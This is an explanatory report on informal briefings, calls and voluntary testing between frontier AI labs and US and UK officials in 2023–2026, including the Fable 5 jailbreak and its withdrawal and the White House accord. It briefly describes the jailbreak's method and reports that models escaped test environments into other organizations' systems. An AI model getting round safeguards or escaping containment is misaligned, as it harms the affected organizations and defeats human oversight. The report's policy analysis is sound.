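# Informal briefings and personal contacts between frontier AI labs and government officials

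## What informal contact between AI labs and governments means

Frontier labs are the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A frontier lab learns what a new model can do before anyone outside does, and some of what it learns concerns governments, for example that a model can break into computer networks or help a novice with a biological weapon. Officials hear about such capabilities largely through informal channels, which are any ways for a lab to inform officials that no statute or regulation requires and that either side can end at will.

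Informal does not mean casual. A lab may sign a written agreement with a government testing body, with clauses on secrecy and intellectual property, and the arrangement is still informal in this sense so long as the lab was free not to sign and remains free to leave. The main channels are these:

- Chief executives and other senior people at a lab meet or phone presidents, ministers and their staff.
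- In a capability briefing, a lab tells officials privately what a model can do, often before release. Anthropic briefed senior US officials in this way about Mythos, a model it held back from the public because of its skill at hacking, as ABC 17 News reported.
- In voluntary review, government staff test a model themselves before its release, with the lab's consent.
- Some lab employees hold security clearances, which are official findings that a person may see classified information, and some labs work with the national laboratories, the Energy Department's research sites, such as Los Alamos.
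- People change employers and take along what they know and whom they can call. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the US government's AI testing institute under President Biden, later joined Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

### Reporting duties and lobbying

For a little under fifteen months, the United States had a legal basis for requiring AI companies to report to the government. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 and based its reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, large models with possible security risks. Each company had to describe its training runs, including planned ones, how it protected them, and who held the model's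 weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behavior out of a model. Until the government wrote guidance for these tests, the company had to report any results it had on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence events and self-replication.

The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, pending a better definition from Commerce. In September 2024 the department proposed requiring companies to report quarterly and answer follow-up questions, as described in Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as recorded in the White House's *Initial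 Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

A duty of this kind fixes in advance which companies must report, what they must report and which department receives it, while an informal channel leaves all of that open to choice. But the legal duty doesn't necessarily yield more. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* points out that the 2023 order compelled companies to share test results but did not encourage them to share the models. The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 compels no such sharing, but it invites labs to hand over the models themselves.

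Lobbying, which seeks a decision, is harder to separate from informal channels because the same people do both, perhaps sometimes in the same phone call. Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the June order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled because he disliked the text, PBS reported. The cancellation reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). The earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. Executives and some of Trump's advisers thought that was too long, CIO Dive reported, and the signed version allows 30.

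As far as the reporting shows, those callers were giving an opinion about a rule, while Anthropic's staff gave officials facts about a model when they briefed them on Mythos. But facts about a model are also the best arguments for or against a rule, so an official who is briefed still has to consider what the lab hopes to gain.

### The offices at the government end

A lab with something to tell the US government can choose among several offices with very different powers. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), sets out most of them.

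The White House staff can set policy and settle disputes between departments. In 2026 the most important contacts there on AI were Susan Wiles, the chief of staff; Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director; and Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy. When Senator Ted Budd wanted the government to keep publishing its tests of AI models, he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios and copied in Wiles and four other senior officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In October Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

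The June order gives the Treasury the lead on an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can share what they know about software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for the voluntary framework for testing new models. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

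The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of NIST, the federal standards institute within the Commerce Department. It tests models by agreement with the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI followed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Insurance Journal reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers frequently gave it versions of their models with reduced safety guardrails. CAISI can test models and give advice, but it has no power to grant or refuse licenses.

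The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts signals and breaks codes, has been in the strongest position since June 2026. Its director uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A lab can decline to give the agency access but cannot opt out of the classified test, and it may never learn the result, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wants "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). VandeHei (2026) argues in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to probe top models for danger. CAISI's 40 evaluations cast doubt on that claim, though tens of thousands of people do work at the NSA's headquarters compound.

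The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, works on defense. It can order civilian federal agencies to secure their systems, and it can offer tools and help to states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

The 2023 executive order directed the Energy Department, which has expertise in weapons, to build tests for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers in AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, directs the energy secretary to work with industry, alongside defense and intelligence officials, on the security of data centers and advanced AI, which could include joint testing.

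In London, the main counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 proposal for how labs should warn governments, lists its functions at that time as testing advanced models, doing basic safety research and helping information circulate. The institute's early access to unreleased models depended on commitments companies made at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. According to the same paper, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark soon called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

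Some of the American names have changed. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts the history of that campaign. CAISI's official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and the NSA's AI Security Center is now the *Super Intelligence Security Center*. Nearly everything written before that date, and some written since, uses the older names.

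### Why Washington leans on informal channels

Officials rely on informal contact partly because the government does not own the technology. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes a government that buys heavily from the AI industry but did not design the technology and could not copy it. Officials therefore have to ask the labs about it. Nguyen notes that even under Biden, only reporting was compulsory, while testing of frontier models was voluntary.

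The other reason is legal. Since January 2025 no general federal rule has replaced the duty that Trump revoked, and the June 2026 order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. In July the Congressional Research Service still described compulsory testing as something Congress might consider, and it warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part. The government does have some power to compel developers, and the same analysis mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But officials can use such a power only against a model whose abilities they have heard about.

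Some states have passed laws on frontier models, including New York and California, according to Pillsbury. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires incident reports within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Those reports go to state bodies, and only after something has gone wrong. The laws may not last in their present form, since a draft bill in Congress in June 2026 would have temporarily suspended certain state AI laws.

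### The five steps of a warning

A warning helps only if someone in the lab notices the danger, the lab decides to report it, the right official hears the warning and understands it, and the government acts. To see how each step can fail, suppose a lab is halfway through training a model that has become able to take over the controllers that run pumps and valves in water plants.

1. Someone in the lab notices. The lab's hacking tests all involve websites and office software, so the model's score looks ordinary. One engineer sees a strange log, takes it for a bug and closes the ticket.
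2. The lab decides to tell. Say the engineer does raise the alarm. The lawyers fear a leak, the launch is five weeks off, and the executives agree to wait until a second team has repeated the result. The second team has other work.
3. The right official hears. Say the lab's head of policy does call Washington. She calls the person she knows, an aide on the White House science staff, who writes a note for the next strategy paper. Nobody at CISA, where people know the water utilities, hears a word.
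4. The official understands. Say the call reaches CISA. The lab's slide shows a test score that rose from 31 to 58 percent. The official has seen many such slides from companies with something to sell, has no copy of the model to try, and takes it for marketing.
5. The government acts. Say the official sees the danger at once. CISA's binding orders reach federal agencies, and the plants belong to thousands of towns, many of which have nobody who could install a patch before the model is out.

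All five failures look the same from outside. The plants don't change, and an official who has heard nothing can't tell whether a lab had nothing to report or kept quiet.

Most of these weak points were familiar by 2024. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which drew on interviews with 66 experts, identified an evaluation gap (tests miss dangerous abilities), a reporting gap (companies have reasons to keep silent), a coordination gap (the government cannot make full use of reports) and a defense gap (no agency is clearly responsible for some risks, such as deception by a model). It does not list failure to understand separately, but its proposal that agencies build the capacity to run tests themselves addresses that problem.

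The same work describes a version of the scenario with a better outcome. A developer discovers, partway through training, that a model can attack critical infrastructure, and reports it to a coordinator, a single government office that receives all such warnings and passes them on. CISA repeats the test and alerts the National Security Council. Agencies then use the model to find and patch weaknesses, and when an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. That outcome depends on the coordinator and on officials who can check the lab's claim for themselves. The Treasury's clearinghouse resembles the coordinator, but it handles software flaws, so a lab worried about what its model can do in biology would have to report it elsewhere. CAISI describes itself on its web page as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, but each lab decides whether to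 contact it first.

### Selectivity, reliability and durability

A channel can carry one warning through all five steps and still be unreliable. Three tests help to judge it over time.

Selectivity is the degree to which a channel carries only some facts, from some labs, to some officials. In August 2026 the White House told major developers that its voluntary testing program would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, Defense One reported. Officials will therefore not learn about open-weight models from that program.

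Reliability is how true, complete and timely a channel's information is. An official who has only had a briefing must take Anthropic's word that Mythos was "far ahead" of other models at cybersecurity, even if the statement is accurate. A CAISI tester with access to the model is better able to check the claim, provided the lab sent the right version early enough.

Durability is how well a channel survives a change of people, a dispute or a new administration. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between the company and the administration. A legal basis does not guarantee durability if a president can remove it with a signature. The 2023 reporting duty ended the day Trump took office, but in May 2026 CAISI could still build on the voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had made with the testing institute in 2024.

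## Meetings and phone calls between company heads and political leaders

A chief executive who reaches a president or minister by phone usually has a few minutes and no engineers on the line. That is enough time to convey urgency, make a request or offer something, but rarely enough to go through test data, such as which version of a model did what, after which instructions, how often, and whether other models can do it too. Most political leaders couldn't judge such data anyway. But they can act or order others to act, so a short call with one of them can matter more than a long technical report to an office without powers.

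The best-known early meetings took place in May 2023. President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility to make safe products, according to a White House (2023) fact sheet. The companies asked for and got a further meeting on cybersecurity. In London that month, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and in June he announced that all three had promised Britain early or priority access to their models. The leaders left the testing to their staff.

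### Amodei at the White House, April 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went to the West Wing on Friday 17 April 2026 to try to settle a dispute with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted his company over limits on military use of its models. Anthropic was suing, but it also had something to offer the government: Mythos Preview, a model still closed to the public. CISA and parts of the intelligence community were already testing it, and the Treasury wanted it too, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the preparations for the meeting. Anthropic had also hired consultants close to Trump.

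Amodei met Susan Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined them. A Trump adviser quoted in Axios' *Scoop* on the meeting said the matter had gone up to Wiles so that she could hear Amodei out and determine "what is bullsh-t". Both sides wanted to avoid discussing the Pentagon dispute and talk about how other departments might use Mythos.

Both sides issued short, friendly statements afterwards. Anthropic called the discussion productive and said it covered cybersecurity, America's lead in the AI race and AI safety. The White House described an "introductory meeting" about collaboration and "shared approaches and protocols". The meeting was about terms, and neither statement suggests that anyone went through test results. There was little need to, since the agencies testing Mythos could see the results for themselves. One official unfriendly to Anthropic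 told Axios that the company was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and that the approach was working.

Trump said he had "no idea" about the meeting. Perhaps Wiles hadn't told him, or perhaps he didn't want to be linked with a company he had ordered every agency to stop using. Either way, a chief executive who has talked to the president's closest aide can't assume the president knows what they discussed.

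### The order Trump dropped on 21 May

Five weeks later, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI security hours before the ceremony. He said he was worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Mitchell reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto czar and still an adviser, and other industry leaders had called beforehand. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* credits Silicon Valley's objections in general and names no caller, so it is hard to say how much influence any one conversation had.

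The draft would have changed what officials learn from labs. According to The Next Web, it made a 90-day review compulsory, gave the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models, and included reporting requirements similar to Biden's. AI companies argued that compulsory tests would slow American innovation, put them at a disadvantage to Chinese firms that face no such tests, and set a precedent for the government to decide what can be sold. These arguments are serious, though the companies had an obvious interest in making them. The order that Trump signed without a ceremony on 2 June made the review voluntary and dropped the formal authority.

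By dropping the draft, Trump also left the government without a regular procedure for objecting to a particular model, which it wanted to do three weeks later.

### Jassy's call and the withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public, on Tuesday 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop people from using its hacking skills. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested it and found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from the accounts of more than half a dozen people on various sides.

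Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up with White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks and markets. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He added that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him, including those from other labs.

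On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Bessent had met with Amodei exactly eight weeks earlier, but a person familiar with Anthropic said the company had received no prior sign that the government considered the export of Fable a security threat.

After several calls, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. It needed government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export (a "deemed export"), so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m., little more than a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, it had switched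 both models off for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted. The order was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it had seen, this exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Anthropic said other public models could find the same ones without a jailbreak, and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a model with the same level of skill. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none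 had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking help.

Lutnick did not specify the danger in his letter, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from the government. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set a process "grounded in technical facts". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers Congress had not designed for AI systems that people use over the internet.

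Officials replied that the bypass did unlock dangerous capabilities. Sacks wrote on X that the problem was serious but "should be easily resolved", and that it was up to Anthropic to act next. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say that no lab can provide such safeguards, since people can jailbreak every current model in some way and there is no known technical fix.

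Amodei spent the weekend on the phone to the administration but made no progress. Jassy had needed only a short conversation to raise the alarm, but answering it required a technical argument about which flaws the model had found, which other models also find them, and how much an attacker would gain. That argument is hard to make to a cabinet secretary by phone. By Sunday Anthropic had senior technical staff in Washington to make the case in person, but by Tuesday those talks had also ended with the controls still in place. On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days.

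### Whether the call caused the controls

An administration official told Axios, according to 9to5Mac, that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed it had jailbroken Mythos. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, adds that the White House feared China would gain access to the model.

Yet officials had distrusted Anthropic well before Jassy called, partly because of the Pentagon quarrel. They were also unhappy about who had access to Mythos, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan draw on. In April Anthropic had given the model to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could find and patch their own weaknesses. It added some 40 US software companies in consultation with security agencies, then sent the government a list of 111 more organizations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. Later it told officials that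 it had added about 50 others.

One addition to the list was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. The longer list still damaged trust, and the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

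Axios also reported that the administration had tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company had no warning. Both may be true if officials asked for a delay without saying that they saw a national security threat or might use export law, but nobody outside those conversations can tell whether that happened.

So the NSA wanted the controls before Amazon found the flaw. Jassy reported a specific flaw, and officials could not easily dismiss him, since Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in the company and had little reason to exaggerate a fault in Anthropic's product. On this evidence, the call triggered the controls, but the reasons for them were older. Without the call, the controls might have come weeks later or never, because the NSA had been pushing for them without success.

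Jassy's other remark to Bessent supports this reading. He said every lab's models worried him, yet the government acted against only one lab. Officials could answer that a flaw in the safeguards matters more when the model is exceptionally good at hacking. That argument depends heavily on how much this jailbreak unlocked, and Herrera and Nolan describe no government test of it between Thursday's call and Friday's letter.

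Amazon reportedly shared a written report with officials, so they did not have to rely on Jassy's spoken account alone. Accounts differ on which model the researchers had jailbroken. Anthropic understood it to be Fable 5, the official who spoke to Axios said Mythos, and RANE describes a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5. The confusion is understandable because Fable was Mythos with safeguards added. Such details are also easily lost when a finding passes from a researcher to a chief executive, then to one cabinet secretary and on to another.

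It is unclear whether Jassy wanted this outcome. Amazon said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. It then stayed out of the negotiations. Some of its employees joked that the company had "snitched".

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September the worry had shifted from human misuse of the models to the models' own behavior. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had escaped test environments, in several cases into other organizations' systems. On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the industry for lunch at the White House. The lunch was closed to the press, but afterwards he led them out to the driveway and took questions for about half an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026).

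The result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump posted on his social media site that evening. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks note in *AISN #83* (2026). The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. Trump signed it with Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's founder Elon Musk, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

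In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the "four layers" of control that each company promises are these:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they must keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
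3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord described in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) does not require companies to notify the government of anything. The article goes through the text clause by clause, and the only body that receives reports is the board committee. If a lab found halfway through training that its model could help a novice make a nerve agent, it could record the finding, have its auditor look at it, report it to the board and correct the problem, and it would have kept every promise in the accord without telling any official. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write better standards, but they did not promise to share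 test results with the government at those meetings.

Officials also could not enforce a duty to notify, even if they found one in the text. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". They already took some of the measures in some form or had promised to, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

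Two other events show how a notification clause might have been useful. A week before the lunch, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The accord sets up no such channel between the US government and its own labs. On the day of the lunch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026) discusses that report alongside the accord in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A government would want to hear of such warnings while it could still act, but under the accord they would have gone no further than OpenAI's board.

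The signatories and the White House disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" and that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Vice President Vance spoke that day in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

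Outside experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California (USC) saw it as an attempt to balance regulation against the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, also at USC, was skeptical of "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the danger. The skeptics have the better case about what the government knows. The accord may still help officials indirectly, because outside audits produce documents, which a determined official could request or a later law could require.

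Trump promised some oversight. He spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and an official to run it. Five days later he announced Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, as Carter reported. The accord gives the government no right to the auditors' findings, so Clayton will have to ask the companies for them.

### When a call is fast and when it is arbitrary

A call to a leader gets quick results when the leader already has the power to act alone. Trump needed nobody's consent to leave an order unsigned, and Lutnick could send a letter under existing export rules. Wiles and Bessent had no such decision to make in April, because any deal over Mythos had to include several agencies and work around a lawsuit and a hostile Pentagon. The meeting ended without an announced decision.

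The administration also moved much faster to remove Fable 5 than to restore it, taking about a day to get it off the market and eighteen days to let it back. Removal required one alarming report and one signature. Restoring the model took longer because the two sides first had to work out how bad a jailbreak must be before the government steps in, which they had not previously discussed.

If a jailbreak really would help criminals break into banks, spending a week on testing before suspending the models could allow expensive break-ins, while the government can reverse a mistaken suspension. This is a good argument for a pause of two or three days, but it gets weaker with each further week, particularly because the withdrawn models included Mythos 5, which defenders were also using.

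The outcome becomes arbitrary when it depends on who happens to be talking to whom. If Jassy's scheduled call had fallen a week later, Anthropic might already have repaired the flaw. If his researchers had spent that week on another lab's model, Bessent would have heard about that lab instead. Access to leaders is also uneven. At the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI's Sam Altman sat beside Trump, and Amodei sat across the table next to the French president. The Straits Times reported that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump. No evidence links seating or donations to the controls. But the government had published no standard for withdrawing a model, so Anthropic could not check whether a rival in the same position would have received the same letter.

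Officials could act almost as quickly and more fairly. When a chief executive calls with a warning, officials can send the finding to CAISI or the NSA that evening, have testers try to reproduce it on several labs' models over the weekend, and show the accused lab the evidence before the deadline.

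## Private briefings on what a new model can do

Officials get more time with a lab in a capability briefing than in a phone call, and they may see the model at work. How much they learn depends mostly on what the lab chooses to show and on whether anyone in the room can judge it.

### How a briefing works

Labs usually offer these briefings, which lets them choose the date, the guests and the model. Semafor reported, for example, that Sam Altman's trip to Washington in July 2026 was part of OpenAI's effort to brief policymakers on its latest model. Officials can also summon the companies, as Vice President Vance did by conference call that spring.

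Labs brief officials ranging from cabinet secretaries to technicians. On 21 April 2026 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to about 50 cyber defenders from across the federal government. Most of them oversee day-to-day security tasks, so they can judge how difficult a hack is. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), the company was also briefing state governments and the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

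Some briefings are off the record, so journalists may attend if they don't publish what they hear. Others are classified, and repeating the secret parts to someone without a security clearance can be a crime. Secrecy helps keep details of unfixed software flaws from leaking, but it also means an aide who learns of a danger to water plants can't simply call a water company to warn it.

The lab may give a demonstration, present test scores or let officials try the model. For a demonstration, the lab can pick a task it knows the model does well, and the audience won't see the failed attempts. Test scores cover many more tasks, but they mean little to a listener who doesn't know how hard the tests are or how much help the model had. Officials who can type in their own questions have the best chance of catching a weakness, if they know what to ask.

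Seeing a model at work can also impress people for the wrong reason. In April 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee saw how jailbroken models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary" afterwards and wanted guardrails, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. His colleague Andy Ogles was struck that most of it was "readily off the shelf". The session made regulation seem more urgent to them, although much of what alarmed them was already publicly available.

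Briefings seldom give officials access to the model. Federal staff who wanted GPT-5.4-Cyber after OpenAI's April event had to apply for it and pass the same vetting as commercial customers. Anthropic said it had briefed CISA on Mythos Preview, but two weeks after the model's announcement the agency still had no access to it, two sources told Axios. The NSA was using Mythos by then, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. (Axios had listed CISA among the testers a few days earlier, but the later story was specifically about CISA's access and is probably right.) Security teams at power plants and banks often look to CISA for advice on what to fix first, and the agency had to base any advice about Mythos on other people's descriptions of it.

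### OpenAI's demonstration of 30 January 2025

The day before President Trump's second inauguration, Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* (2025) reported that Altman would hold a closed-door briefing for US officials on 30 January. It also relayed a rumor from inside the industry that a top company, "possibly OpenAI", would soon announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents" that could do complex human tasks. Axios' examples included building and delivering new payment software, analyzing an investment from thousands of sources, and organizing a company retreat down to the dinner booking.

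Axios reported both the briefing and the rumor about super-agents, but did not say that Altman would show them there. It warned that the AI world is "full of hype" and quoted an OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, complaining about the hype too. Later coverage soon dropped those cautions. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to unveil "Ph.D.-level super-agents" at the end of January* combined the rumor and the briefing, saying the super-agents would reportedly feature at the meeting. It also noted that OpenAI itself had announced the meeting in its economic blueprint that month.

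Members of Congress, their staff and representatives of the new administration attended, including Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Senator Mike Rounds, according to Axios' *AI+* (2025). Policy experts and journalists also attended on off-the-record terms, according to the newsletter. The "closed-door" event was therefore closed to the public but not to journalists, and much of what happened soon came out.

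Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, showed them deep research, a tool that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. According to a New York Times account in the Deccan Herald, Weil asked the tool to help an imaginary Senate aide prepare for a hearing on Albert Einstein's nomination as energy secretary. It produced a report on Einstein's background and personality, with five questions that a senator could ask him. The tool needed five to 30 minutes for research that Weil said would take a person "anywhere from 30 minutes to 30 days".

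Three days later OpenAI released deep research to subscribers of its $200-a-month plan. It came close to one of the examples in the advance report, the investment analysis. Another OpenAI tool, released the week before, could book a restaurant table, which is a small part of organizing a retreat. Neither tool could build and deliver payment software. OpenAI admitted that deep research could confuse rumors with authoritative information and often failed to convey how uncertain its findings were.

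One guest, Oren Cass of the conservative think tank American Compass, called the preview "wholly unimpressive" and thought other labs had already demonstrated the same technology. Google had indeed released a similar tool, also named Deep Research, in December. But the event may still have been useful to people who don't follow product launches. Axios reported that it was partly meant to acquaint Washington's leaders with coming capabilities so they would be less likely to be caught off guard, and research agents did later become an ordinary part of office work.

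Officials learned much less about danger from the event. The published accounts mention no test results on misuse. OpenAI released its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers safety testing, on 25 February, 26 days after the demonstration. On the day of the event, OpenAI also announced a deal to put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and it wanted to show how AI could help the American economy.

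Axios called this the first time OpenAI had previewed new technology for US government officials before release. That is true only if members of Congress don't count as officials. Altman had previewed GPT-4 for some of them at an off-the-record breakfast in January 2023, two months before its release, according to the New York Times article *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*.

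### Who heard about Mythos Preview, and when

Anthropic's briefings on Mythos Preview were about a danger and led to action within days. They are much harder to document than OpenAI's event because no journalist attended them.

When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it said publicly that it was in discussions with US officials about the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities", ITPro reported. The company did not specify in that statement which offices were involved or when the discussions took place.

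The details come from Anthropic too, mostly through people whom the reporters don't name. Nextgov's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) cites a company official who said that Anthropic had briefed senior officials across the government before any external release, and that the discussions had included CISA and CAISI. The same claim appears in Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access* and in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* also quotes an unnamed spokesperson, whose sentence about "bringing government into the loop early" matches Nextgov's word for word and reads like a prepared statement. All four outlets got the claim from the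 company, and none quotes anyone at CISA or CAISI confirming it.

Other reports offer some support. A source "close to the matter" told Reuters that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the release, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), though that source may well work for Anthropic. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that a White House briefing on the latest models helped to alarm Vance, but doesn't say who gave it.

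It is even less clear when the warnings began. On 29 March, nine days before the announcement, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, wrote on 10 April that the warnings had begun "at least a month ago". She credits Axios, but its 29 March article gives no starting date. The evidence therefore supports nine days' notice, though a month is possible.

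Some officials may have heard about the model from the news rather than from Anthropic. About two weeks before the launch, Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post about Mythos through a misconfigured website system, and Fortune obtained it. So senior officials' worry by early April doesn't prove that Anthropic had briefed them.

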